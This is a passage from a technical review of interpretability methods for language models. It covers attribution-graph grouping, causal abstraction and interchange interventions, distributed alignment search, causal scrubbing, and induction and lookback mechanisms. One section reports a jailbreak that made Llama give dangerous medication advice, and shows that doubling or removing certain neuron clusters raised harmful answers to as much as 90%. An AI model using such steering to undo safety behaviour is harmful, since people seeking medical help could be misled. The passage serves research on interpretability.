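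To compare the descriptions with human ones, Arora and colleagues used eight groups that people had already made for the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B. An expert and a language model each described the groups, and a second model used the descriptions to predict the profiles. For input attributions, the predictions correlated with the true values at 0.78 on average for the expert's descriptions and 0.77 for the model's. For output contributions, the averages were 0.65 for the expert's and 0.81 for the model's. The comparison somewhat favours the language model, since it could submit the best of 20 attempts and another language model did the scoring. It also tests only how well existing groups are described, not whether ADAG would have formed them.

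ADAG's clusters resemble the human ones but don't match them exactly. One is labeled "Dallas Texas", which suggests it mixes the two steps the original diagram separates. Setting it to zero reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Setting a cluster for capital cities to zero made the model answer "Texas". Most of the other clusters had little effect by themselves.

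The boundaries between clusters are blurry. A silhouette score compares how similar items are to their own cluster and to the nearest other one, with 1 for perfect separation and 0 for none. ADAG scored 0.19 with 64 clusters and 0.07 with 16. Standard clustering methods did worse, with mostly negative scores, but ADAG's low scores still mean that many neurons would fit almost as well in another cluster. The researchers also choose the number of clusters by hand.

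ADAG's second test concerned a jailbreak, a prompt that got Llama to give dangerous advice about medication in 28% of its answers. Arora and colleagues set each cluster's activations to zero or doubled them, and counted harmful answers:

| Cluster's label | Harmful answers at zero | Harmful answers when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
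| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The "pills safety redirect" cluster, which has only 13 neurons, works as its name suggests. But removing two other clusters had the opposite effect to the one their labels imply. Removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers, and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. Arora and colleagues think that the "urgent medication reminders" cluster may be responsible for following instructions in general. The clusters clearly affect the model's behaviour, but someone relying only on the labels would have predicted several of these effects wrongly.

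### Asking a language model to group the features

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tried a simpler approach in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from example texts, sort the descriptions into supernodes, and then merge or discard groups. Annotating a heavily pruned graph cost about five cents, and a dense one about 60 cents.

They compared the results with 15 graphs of Gemma 2 2B that people had annotated, using two tests. In one, a language model saw a group's description and had to pick out the group's feature from ten. In the other, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activate the group:

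| Grouping | Picks the right feature | Picks the right texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 100 most influential features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The human and automatic groups score about equally on the text test, which is the fairer one. GPT-5 mini formed its groups from written descriptions of the features, so a test that uses those descriptions to identify the members favors its groups. People also had other information, such as the edges. As with ADAG, these scores measure how well the names fit the groups, so two groupings that put different features together could both score highly.

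Patel and colleagues then tried 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about countries. The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. It missed the relevant features in two of the others, and the pruned graph for the third contained none. Suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely and doubling them made it more likely, even on questions the model had initially got wrong. The method did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

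When annotation takes little effort, researchers can also search for behaviour nobody has thought of. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for snippets from Wikipedia, had another language model rate how interesting they were, and read the top ten, two of which they found interesting. In one, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. The model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", so these features may reflect planning. In the other, the model seemed to consider several Academy Award categories in parallel. Nobody read the other 990 graphs, so the result doesn't show how common interesting graphs are.

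### How grouping can create a tidy story

Grouping can even produce a chain of steps that doesn't exist. Suppose that four features have the following connections:

- "Dallas" excites Texas feature 1, which has no effect on the answer.
- Texas feature 2 excites "Austin" but receives nothing from "Dallas".

An analyst who groups both Texas features into one box gets an arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "Texas" to "Austin". The diagram shows a two-step path, but no information travels along it. Two obvious interventions would seem to confirm the diagram, because suppressing "Dallas" weakens the "Texas" box and suppressing the "Texas" box weakens "Austin". Only suppressing "Dallas" and measuring "Austin" would expose the mistake, and even this test could miss it if "Dallas" also affects "Austin" directly.

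Choosing what to include adds to the problem. The hand-made groups in the neuron version of the Dallas study left out more than 90% of the influential neurons. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a maths problem". The diagrams also include some features with several unrelated meanings if one of them suits the prompt. For example, the "Michael Jordan" group contains a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

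A feature's name can be wrong even when it looks obvious. Ameisen and colleagues took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct the name because they could check every sum of two numbers below 100, but there is no complete set of inputs to check for a feature like "harmful request".

When a language model groups the features, its prior knowledge can also affect the groups. In Patel and colleagues' method, GPT-5 mini is given the prompt and the studied model's three most likely answers, and its training presumably included the fact that Dallas is in Texas. This could lead it to form a "Texas" group from whatever features are available.

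### Splitting and reshuffling the groups

An analyst can test a group by splitting it. If the "Texas" features form one step, suppressing a random half of them should have the same kind of effect as suppressing the other half, making other capitals more likely without changing "say a capital". If suppressing one half produces the whole effect, the group is too large. If suppressing either half has no effect but suppressing the whole group does, the halves may be compensating for each other. The analyst can also split the group by meaning, such as by separating Texan law from Texan geography. In the example with the false chain, splitting the "Texas" box would show that its two features are unrelated.

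Reshuffling tests whether the boundaries between groups matter. The analyst moves features between groups at random, keeping each group's size and matching features by layer and position, then recalculates the arrows and repeats the interventions. If more than a few in a hundred reshuffled groupings predict the effects at least as well as the original, the boundaries have little support. Patel and colleagues used random groups to run a version of this test on descriptions, and the real groups clearly did better than the random ones. The test would be harder to pass for interventions, because suppressing any large set of influential features may change the answer.

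Another useful check is to give the same graph to two analysts and count how often they put the same pair of features together. To test an automatic annotator, an analyst could pair the features from the Dallas question with the wrong prompt, such as a question about Oakland. If the annotator reports a "California" group, it is relying on the prompt instead of the features.

Finally, the features in a group should keep responding similarly on new prompts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) checks this as part of the grouping by comparing how features respond to related prompts. If half of the "Texas" features stop firing when the question is about Houston, those features were probably not representing the state.

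## Testing a higher-level account against the network

A diagram with boxes for "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin" is a hypothesis about the steps a model takes, and swapping "Texas" for "California" was an informal test of one of those steps. Causal abstraction makes this kind of test precise. The researcher writes the proposed steps as a short algorithm and decides which part of the network should hold each intermediate value. Replacing an intermediate value in the algorithm with its value from another input gives a predicted answer. The researcher then makes the same replacement in the network and checks whether its answer matches the prediction.

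### Copying an intermediate value

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. Suppose the proposed account is:

1. *P* = *a* + *b*
2. answer = *P* + *c*

Correct answers don't support this account over others, because adding *b* and *c* first gives the same sum. The researcher therefore picks a site for *P*, the units whose activations are thought to hold it, and performs an interchange intervention there. This is activation patching with a stricter criterion.

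In one example, the source input is (4, 5, 6) and the base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the network normally outputs 6. According to the account, the site holds *P* = 4 + 5 = 9 when the network runs on the source. If the researcher copies those activations into the run on the base, the output should become 9 + 3 = 12. A circuit search measures how much a patch changes the metric, while this test requires the output to change from 6 to exactly 12.

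If the site is wrong, the answer will usually not be 12. It stays at 6 if later layers don't use the site, becomes 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 if the site holds only *a*, and becomes 15 if the site holds the finished total. But an answer of 12 doesn't settle which account is right. The network might instead compute *Q* = *b* + *c* first and then add *a*. If the site holds *Q*, copying it also gives 1 + (5 + 6) = 12.

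The two accounts agree here because every number in the source is 3 higher than in the base. With (2, 4, 7) as the source, the differences are 1, 2 and 4, and every possibility gives a different answer:

| What the site holds | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 | 6 |
| *a* | 9 | 7 |
| *b* | 9 | 8 |
| *c* | 9 | 10 |
| *a* + *b* (the proposed account) | 12 | 9 |
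| *a* + *c* | 12 | 11 |
| *b* + *c* (the rival account) | 12 | 12 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 13 |

A researcher should work out what the rival accounts predict before choosing the inputs. A large random sample of input pairs will include many for which the accounts predict different results, but a small or very regular set may not.

### The condition and the score

The full definition needs a high-level account, a site in the network for each of its variables, and a map that translates the activations at each site into a value of the variable. The account is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input and every intervention,

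map(network's state after the intervention) = account's state after the matching intervention

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating first and then intervening on the account. In the example, intervening on the network's activations and computing 9 + 3 in the account must both give 12.

"Every intervention" includes setting a site to activations that no input would produce. Nobody can test all of these, so researchers copy only values that arise from real inputs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy:

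accuracy = pairs for which the network's answer after the swap matches the account's / all pairs tested

If *a*, *b* and *c* are digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source inputs. According to *PLOT* (2026), which proposes a faster way to find sites, a high score supports the account on the pairs tested but doesn't prove that the account is an exact abstraction of the network.

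The score also has a baseline above zero. If later layers do not use the site, the answer never changes, which is correct whenever base and source have the same *P*. Two random digits give a match 6.7% of the time. A variable with two equally common values matches half the time, so a score of 50% may mean the researcher has found nothing. One remedy is to count only pairs for which the account predicts a change in the answer.

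Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a version of BERT that they had trained to judge how two sentences are logically related. The sentences were full of words like "every", "no" and "not". Their account works up a tree, relating first pairs of words, then phrases, then whole sentences. In a sample of 1,000 examples, they looked for the largest subset in which every swap between two examples gave the predicted answer. With BERT, they found a substantial subset for nearly every variable in the account. The subsets were much smaller with an older type of network that did badly on the task.

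They also trained probes to detect the relation between two noun phrases. The probes succeeded at almost every location tested, whereas swaps worked at only a few. Since probes detect only correlations, the swaps are much better evidence of where the network computes the relation.

### Learning the site

A variable need not occupy its own set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a tiny example, a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1:

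*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

output is "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ > 1.8

The account has one variable for each input and combines them with AND. Suppose the neuron *h*₁ holds the first variable. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), copying this variable from the source to the base should make the output true. But copying *h*₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the output stays false.

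The account is correct, but the guess about the site is wrong because the two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20°. If we rotate the activations back, we recover *x*₁ and *x*₂. If we then replace *x*₁ with 1 and rotate forward again, we get 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the output becomes true.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions *k* that the variable may occupy. For activations *h* and a rotation *R*, the swap is

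new *h* = *R*⁻¹ [first *k* entries of *R h* from the source, remaining entries of *R h* from the base]

The network then finishes its computation. Gradient descent adjusts *R* until its answers match the account's as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as activation patching in a transformed basis. A later version of the method, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions to swap. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains the network instead of the rotation, so that the network acquires the account's structure.

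Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that compares two pairs of objects. The network should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They compared three accounts with the network's first layer:

| Intermediate values in the account | Best score with DAS | Best score searching groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 |
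| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The first two accounts are compatible, since the second only omits a step of the first. The third also gives correct answers but scores no better than chance, so the method can reject an account that fits the network's behaviour. However, these scores come from the same data that DAS used to learn the rotation.

An account can also get a perfect score and still be wrong about which step the network has reached. In the adding network, swapping a site that stores *a* and *b* separately would give the same answers as swapping a site that stores their sum. A researcher can try to tell the two apart by splitting the site. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (2, 4, 7), swapping only the part for *a* would give 7, but swapping part of a stored sum could not.

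Geiger and colleagues ran this check with a second rotation inside the first. In the object-matching network, they could not extract the identity of the first object from the site for "the left pair matches". But in a version of BERT that predicted whether one sentence follows from another, they could split a site with a perfect score for "the first word implies the second" almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. The site had seemed to hold a relation, such as that being a dog implies being a mammal, but it held only the words that a later step would need to compare.

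### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually change an intermediate value and check that the answer changes correctly. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, checks that the answer stays the same when it should. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes causal scrubbing as testing hypotheses through resampling that preserves behaviour.

In the adding network, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (0, 3, 8) both have *P* = 3. Suppose we copy the site's activations from a run on the second input into a run on the first. If the site holds only *P*, the answer should still be 6. If it holds the finished total, the answer becomes 11. If it holds only *a*, the answer becomes 5.

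An unused site would also pass this test, since copying its activations changes nothing. Causal scrubbing therefore also replaces the activations of everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis, using values from random inputs. If the real computation happens in one of those parts, the network's answers will be wrong. This helps find parts missing from an account, which swapping only the proposed sites can miss.

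The two methods complement each other. Scrubbing alone wouldn't show that *P* is a sum, because a site that stores *a* and *b* separately would also pass. Swapping the site and then trying to split it would show this.

### Joining tested parts

An account of reasoning may have many steps, and it would be convenient to test each one separately and then combine the results. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, set out conditions for doing so. Ordinary causal abstraction compares the overall behavior of the network and the account under interventions. Lorenz and Tull add a stronger version that requires each step of the account to match its own part of the network.

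For the adding network, let *f* be the part that writes to the site and *g* the part that reads from it, and let τ be the map from activations at the site to values of *P*. Treating the network's output as a number, the conditions for the two parts are

τ(*f*(*a*, *b*)) = *a* + *b*

*g*(*h*, *c*) = τ(*h*) + *c*, for any activations *h* at the site

If both hold, we can put *f*(*a*, *b*) in place of *h*:

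*g*(*f*(*a*, *b*), *c*) = τ(*f*(*a*, *b*)) + *c* = *a* + *b* + *c*

The joined parts therefore satisfy the account without a further test, and more parts can follow in the same way.

This works only if both conditions use the same map τ. Suppose one team finds where the network writes *P* and another finds a site from which later layers seem to read it. Both could report perfect scores, but those scores would support no conclusion about the two parts together unless the sites and maps agree. The parts must also have no connections that the account leaves out. This is hard to satisfy in a transformer because every later layer can read *a* and *b* directly from the residual stream.

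A higher-level account rarely matches the network exactly, so the account as a whole can be poorly supported even when each of its steps is well supported. If each of ten steps matches 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten match only about 60% of the time.

The reverse inference also fails, because a network can give the right answers even if its parts don't match the steps. Suppose the first part represents 9 + 9 as 17, and a side connection adds the missing 1 to the answer. The network is always right on ordinary inputs. But if we copy the site from a source with *a* = *b* = 9 into the base (1, 2, 3), the answer is 20 instead of 21. Lorenz and Tull introduce the stronger condition and leave open how often real examples satisfy it.

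### How much the map is allowed to do

DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm for its task.

The proof assumes that a layer's activations differ for every input, so an unrestricted map can identify the input from them and compute *a* + *b*, *b* + *c* or any other intermediate value itself. After a swap, the map has to convert the altered values back into activations. It can produce any activations that make the later layers give the answer the account predicts, as long as such activations exist. The map is then doing the addition, and the network might do it in an entirely different way.

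The proof assumes that the network solves the task, but Sutter and colleagues' experiments show that this assumption isn't necessary in practice. They replaced the rotation with a trainable, reversible neural network. On the object-matching task, this non-linear map scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

They also tested Pythia language models on indirect object identification, where the answer is the name that occurs once. Their account had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names appeared in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. The non-linear map scored 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. It could also match the account to two small models that never learned the task.

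The largest of these models, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. A linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance. This is a good practical reason to prefer linear maps, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn that intuition into a formal argument. Another reason, given in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), is that a linear intervention has a definite size, so researchers can check whether it moves the activations much further than ordinary swaps do.

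Some networks may represent a variable non-linearly, and a linear search would then wrongly reject a correct account. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the relevant features are linear. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complicated a map to allow.

Testing on new inputs also helps, but only if they differ enough from the training data. The non-linear maps did well on unseen sentences that used the same names as the training data, but scored low on sentences with entirely new names. If the model identifies the repeated name whatever that name is, a correct map should work for new names too, so testing on new names is much better than randomly splitting the sentences.

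The theorem also gives little indication of how easily researchers can find such a map. On the object-matching task, even the non-linear map scored only about 50% for the account based on the first object's identity. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small. A perfect map may always exist, but a limited one that has to work on new inputs can still fail to fit a wrong account to the network.

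### A linear map can join unrelated directions

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a map can create a false variable from two directions in a network's activations. One direction reflects a property of the input and the other affects the output, but the network doesn't use the first to set the second.

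In an invented model, one direction records whether the subject of a sentence is male (−1) or female (+1), and another makes the verb singular below zero and plural above it. Gender has no effect on the verb, so "the man" at (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" at (+1, −0.5) both get a singular verb. A researcher proposes the false account that female subjects take plural verbs, and DAS chooses the diagonal halfway between the two directions as the site. Copying the diagonal component from "the woman" into "the man" adds 1 to both coordinates and gives (0, +0.5). The verb becomes plural, as the false account predicts.

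Sutter and colleagues found such a site in Pythia-1b, using maps that combine a rotation with a linear adjustment of two dimensions. In a more plausible account, Llama-3.1-8B computes a "carry the one" variable when it adds two-digit numbers. The variable is 1 if the last digits add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise, so it is 1 for 27 + 64 = 91 and 0 for 18 + 11 = 29. If this account is right, copying the variable from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 91 to 81.

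A rotation alone could not produce this effect reliably, but the slightly more flexible map could. When Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions that the map had found, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. If the two dimensions held the carry, removing them should have caused many errors. Other parts of the model might have compensated, as backup heads do, so this evidence isn't conclusive. But Sutter and colleagues could also use the same carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which makes it unlikely that the map had found a real carrying step.

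Plotting the two dimensions helps distinguish real variables from false ones. In a control test with real subject-verb agreement, singular prompts were in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural prompts were in the region that produces plural verbs. In the false cases, one direction separated the prompts and a perpendicular direction controlled the answer.

Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Makelov and colleagues had earlier described a similar illusion, in which the property of the input is recorded in a direction that has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a real representation can also overlap with such directions, so the overlap alone doesn't make a result false, and that an intervention can still be useful for predicting and controlling a model. That defence works if the goal is control, but the ablation is more informative than being able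 to control the model if the goal is to find out whether Llama carries the one.

### Many accounts of one small network

Even if every map is simple, more than one account may pass the test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough for them to list all its possible circuits. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

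The first step was to find circuits, and the second was to interpret them. Of the possible circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each neuron in a circuit could be labelled with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. On average, a circuit had about 536 consistent sets of labels, giving over 45,000 explanations in total.

Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network was less permissive, but it didn't give a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR and found perfect interchange-intervention accuracy for both. The algorithms' steps could be assigned to parts of the network in 159 ways, even after leaving out assignments that only restricted another one.

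Larger networks made the problem worse. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment of an algorithm's steps.

However, a network that computes XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, which gives researchers very few ways to distinguish between accounts. A language model can receive far more varied prompts. Some of Méloux and colleagues' results support this objection. Training one network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, although the decrease stopped being significant after four functions. But they also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. These experiments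 don't establish whether, in a large language model, the richer inputs rule out more candidate accounts than the network's size adds.

Choosing the simplest explanation is of limited help because, as Méloux and colleagues point out, one extra node is a poor reason to dismiss an entirely different account. In their position paper on dead salmons, they give two reasons why several explanations can fit the same behaviour. Sometimes the data are too limited to distinguish between explanations, and restricting the kinds of explanation allowed can help. In other cases, the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour, so two accounts may both be right. Researchers then need more targeted interventions, such as disabling one mechanism to see whether another takes over.

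### Finding where an account holds

An accuracy of 70% could mean that an account is roughly right everywhere, or exactly right for most inputs and wrong for the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, separate these possibilities by looking for groups of inputs within which almost all swaps work. They then train a classifier to predict a new input's group, which tests whether the division reflects something about the network or only fits the sample.

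They tried this on a GPT-2 Small they had trained to evaluate "(A and B) or C". The formula "(A or C) and (B or C)" always gives the same result, so the model's answers can't be used to tell which of the two it uses. DAS found an early site that seemed to hold the final answer, but swaps worked only 78% of the time. The swaps worked well within a group of inputs for which "A and B" was false. For these inputs the answer equals C, which suggested that the site held C and that "A and B" was a separate step.

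Li and colleagues added this step to the account and found a site in the network that matches it almost perfectly. They conclude that the model uses the first formula, because only that formula contains "A and B" as an intermediate value. Given the XOR results, finding one formula's steps is more convincing if a search for the other formula's steps fails.

The method also worked in a language model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which had to retrieve one of ten facts listed in a prompt, such as who filled which container with what. According to the account, the model finds the position of the relevant fact in the list and then looks up the answer there. Only 24% of pairs gave the predicted answer when swapped in both directions. The account held for the first three facts and the last one, but mostly failed for the six in between. A classifier that used the model's internal features picked out a group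 of new inputs on which the account was 98% accurate. This result is more useful than a low overall score because it shows where to look for a second mechanism.

High accuracy within a group can be trivial. In another test, Li and colleagues looked for a site in Llama-3.1-8B that holds the language spoken in a city. Overall accuracy was 14.3%, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping one English-speaking city's language for another's shouldn't change the answer, so even a site the model doesn't use could score well. Li and colleagues treat this case as a failure to isolate language.

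If several accounts pass all these tests, researchers don't always have to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. For someone who only wants to predict or control a model, two accounts are equally good if they agree on every input and intervention that matters for that purpose. If they disagree about one of those interventions, that intervention is the obvious one to test next.

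## Three conclusions about reasoning built from repeated parts

Published conclusions usually rest on only some of these tests. Three influential papers draw broad conclusions from small patterns of attention heads: that induction heads drive in-context learning, that language models use "lookbacks" to track beliefs, and that symbolic mechanisms support abstract reasoning. Each argument combines interventions, correlations and inference, so it helps to check which of these supports each step.

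### Induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use the text in its prompt to make better predictions, without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it, might account for most in-context learning in large models. Literal copying is unlikely to explain that much, so their hypothesis includes "fuzzy" versions of the circuit that match similar tokens as well as identical ones.

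They measured how much easier prediction becomes as a text goes on:

in-context learning score = average loss on the 500th token − average loss on the 50th token

If the loss is 2.6 on the 50th token and 2.2 on the 500th, the score is −0.4. A more negative score means more in-context learning.

Their six arguments draw on 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of heads:

| Finding | Kind of evidence |
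|---|---|
| Induction heads form early in training, just when the score improves sharply | Correlation |
| Changing the architecture so that induction heads can form at a different time moves the improvement too | Intervention, but on the whole architecture |
| Ablating induction heads in small models greatly reduces in-context learning | Intervention on the heads |
| Heads that copy literal sequences also seem to handle abstract patterns | Observed examples |
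| The mechanism found in small models could also support fuzzy matching | Inference |
| Many measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones | Inference from a trend |

Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models. For small models with MLPs, they rated the evidence that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning as medium but still causal. For large models, they rated it as medium and correlational. The hypothesis is about large models, so its main claim has the weakest support. A lot changes early in training, and anything else that formed in the same period would correlate with improved in-context learning just as well.

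### Function-vector heads

Other researchers had meanwhile found a second candidate while studying few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples of a task, such as "hot: cold, tall: short", before a new case. Some heads produce a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to a model's activations can make the model perform the task even without useful examples in the prompt.

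Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two candidates in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples ("hot: short, tall: cold") and put the average back in:

function-vector score = probability of the right answer with the average inserted − probability without it

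In seven of the models, none of the top 2% of heads by function-vector score were also in the top 2% by induction score. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. But the heads in each group typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other group's score, so ablating a large set of induction heads also removes some function-vector heads. Earlier studies had not accounted for this. Yin and Steinhardt ablated each type while leaving the top 2% of the other type in place.

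Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. The two types of head had similar effects in the smallest model, and the gap between them grew with model size.

The loss-based measure that Olsson and colleagues had used gave different results. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads affected this measure more than function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed in larger models. Much of the apparent disagreement between the papers therefore comes from using one name for two abilities. Olsson and colleagues had noted both definitions and explained why they chose theirs.

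The few-shot comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected those heads because they help the model answer few-shot prompts, and then measured accuracy on few-shot prompts. They selected induction heads by their attention on random tokens, which is much less closely related to few-shot accuracy. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Some heads also score highly on both measures, so an ablation that spares them can't show which of their two functions helps the model.

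The two types also develop at different times. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores at first, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction. They conjecture that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads. This conjecture doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. A direct test would be to remove induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still develop.

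Induction heads remain important for other kinds of in-context learning. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) had models learn patterns in synthetic token sequences and then set the output of every induction head to zero. Performance fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse than before, while ablating the same number of random heads made little difference.

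The original conclusion has therefore narrowed. Induction heads are necessary for some in-context learning, especially of patterns in sequences. Few-shot tasks depend more on function-vector heads, at least in models of up to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

### Lookbacks in stories about beliefs

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how models answer questions about what characters in a story believe. They wrote CausalToM, a dataset of simple stories in which two characters each fill a container. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. If neither can see what the other does, the model should say that Carla believes the cup contains coffee, but answer "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

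Prakash and colleagues found one pattern at several points in this computation and named it the lookback:

1. The model has a piece of reference information, such as "second character".
2. It copies this information to two places. One copy, the address, is stored at an earlier token beside some information that might be useful later, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token.
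3. At the later token, an attention head matches the pointer with the address and fetches the payload.

Let *r* be the reference behind the pointer, *r′* the reference behind an address, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ the matrices that make the two copies. In the notation used for induction heads, the attention score is roughly

score = (*C*₁*r*)ᵀ QK (*C*₂*r′*)

and it is large when *r* and *r′* are the same. Induction heads rely on K-composition, whereas a lookback combines it with Q-composition, because earlier heads supply both the key and the query.

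The references in these stories are ordering IDs, which record whether a character, container or drink is the first or second of its kind. To answer the question about Carla and the cup, the model would use two lookbacks:

- **Binding lookback.** The word "coffee" carries the address "second character, second container" and the payload "second drink". The question produces a pointer with the same character and container, so the model retrieves "second drink".
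- **Answer lookback.** "Second drink" now serves as a pointer. It matches an address at the word "coffee", and the payload is the word itself.

For Bob and the cup, the pointer is "first character, second container". It matches neither drink, so the answer is "unknown".

### Swapping the pointers

Prakash and colleagues tested this account with interchange interventions, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model answered correctly.

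Their most convincing result concerns the last token of the prompt. Suppose the original story is the one above and the right answer is "coffee". A second story mentions Carla and her cup first and has different drinks, so the answer to the same question is "tea". The researchers copy the last token's activations from the second story into the first. If they do this in late layers, the account predicts that the output will be "tea", because the model has already fetched the answer. If they do it in earlier layers, the activations contain only the pointer "first drink", so the account predicts "beer", the first drink in the original story and the wrong answer to both prompts.

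Both predictions held. This is difficult to explain if the model simply carries the word for the drink forward. Other swaps placed the remaining parts of the account:

| Where the researchers swapped activations | Layers where the answer changed as predicted | What the account places there |
|---|---|---|
| Words for characters and containers | 20–34 | Original references |
| Words for drinks | 33–38 | Addresses and payloads |
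| Last token | 34–52 | Pointer to the answer |
| Last token | After 56 | The answer |

The first row also includes a useful prediction that swapping the original references should leave the answer unchanged. The swap should change the pointer and the address together, so they would still match. The answer changed only when the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed.

For stories with a sentence saying that one character can observe the other, Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback, which uses a "visibility ID" to fetch information about the observed character. Swapping activations at the visibility sentence changed the answer in layers 10–23, and swapping them at the later tokens changed it after layer 31. Between these ranges, neither swap changed the answer alone, but doing both did. We would expect this if one place holds an address and the other holds a pointer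 that has to match it.

### How much of this is about beliefs

The interventions are good evidence for the lookbacks but weaker evidence that the model tracks beliefs. If neither character can see the other, asking what Carla believes the cup contains is much like asking what Carla put in the cup, and a model with no representation of beliefs could use the same two lookbacks to answer. Only the visibility lookback depends on who could have seen what. Prakash and colleagues think its payload contains the observed character's ordering ID, but they could not determine this from stories with only two characters. The prompt also states the rule that characters believe only what they did themselves or could observe.

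The evidence about particular attention heads is correlational. The researchers looked for heads that might perform the answer lookback by measuring how strongly each head's weights read from the relevant directions in the residual stream. They didn't ablate these heads to see whether the lookback stopped.

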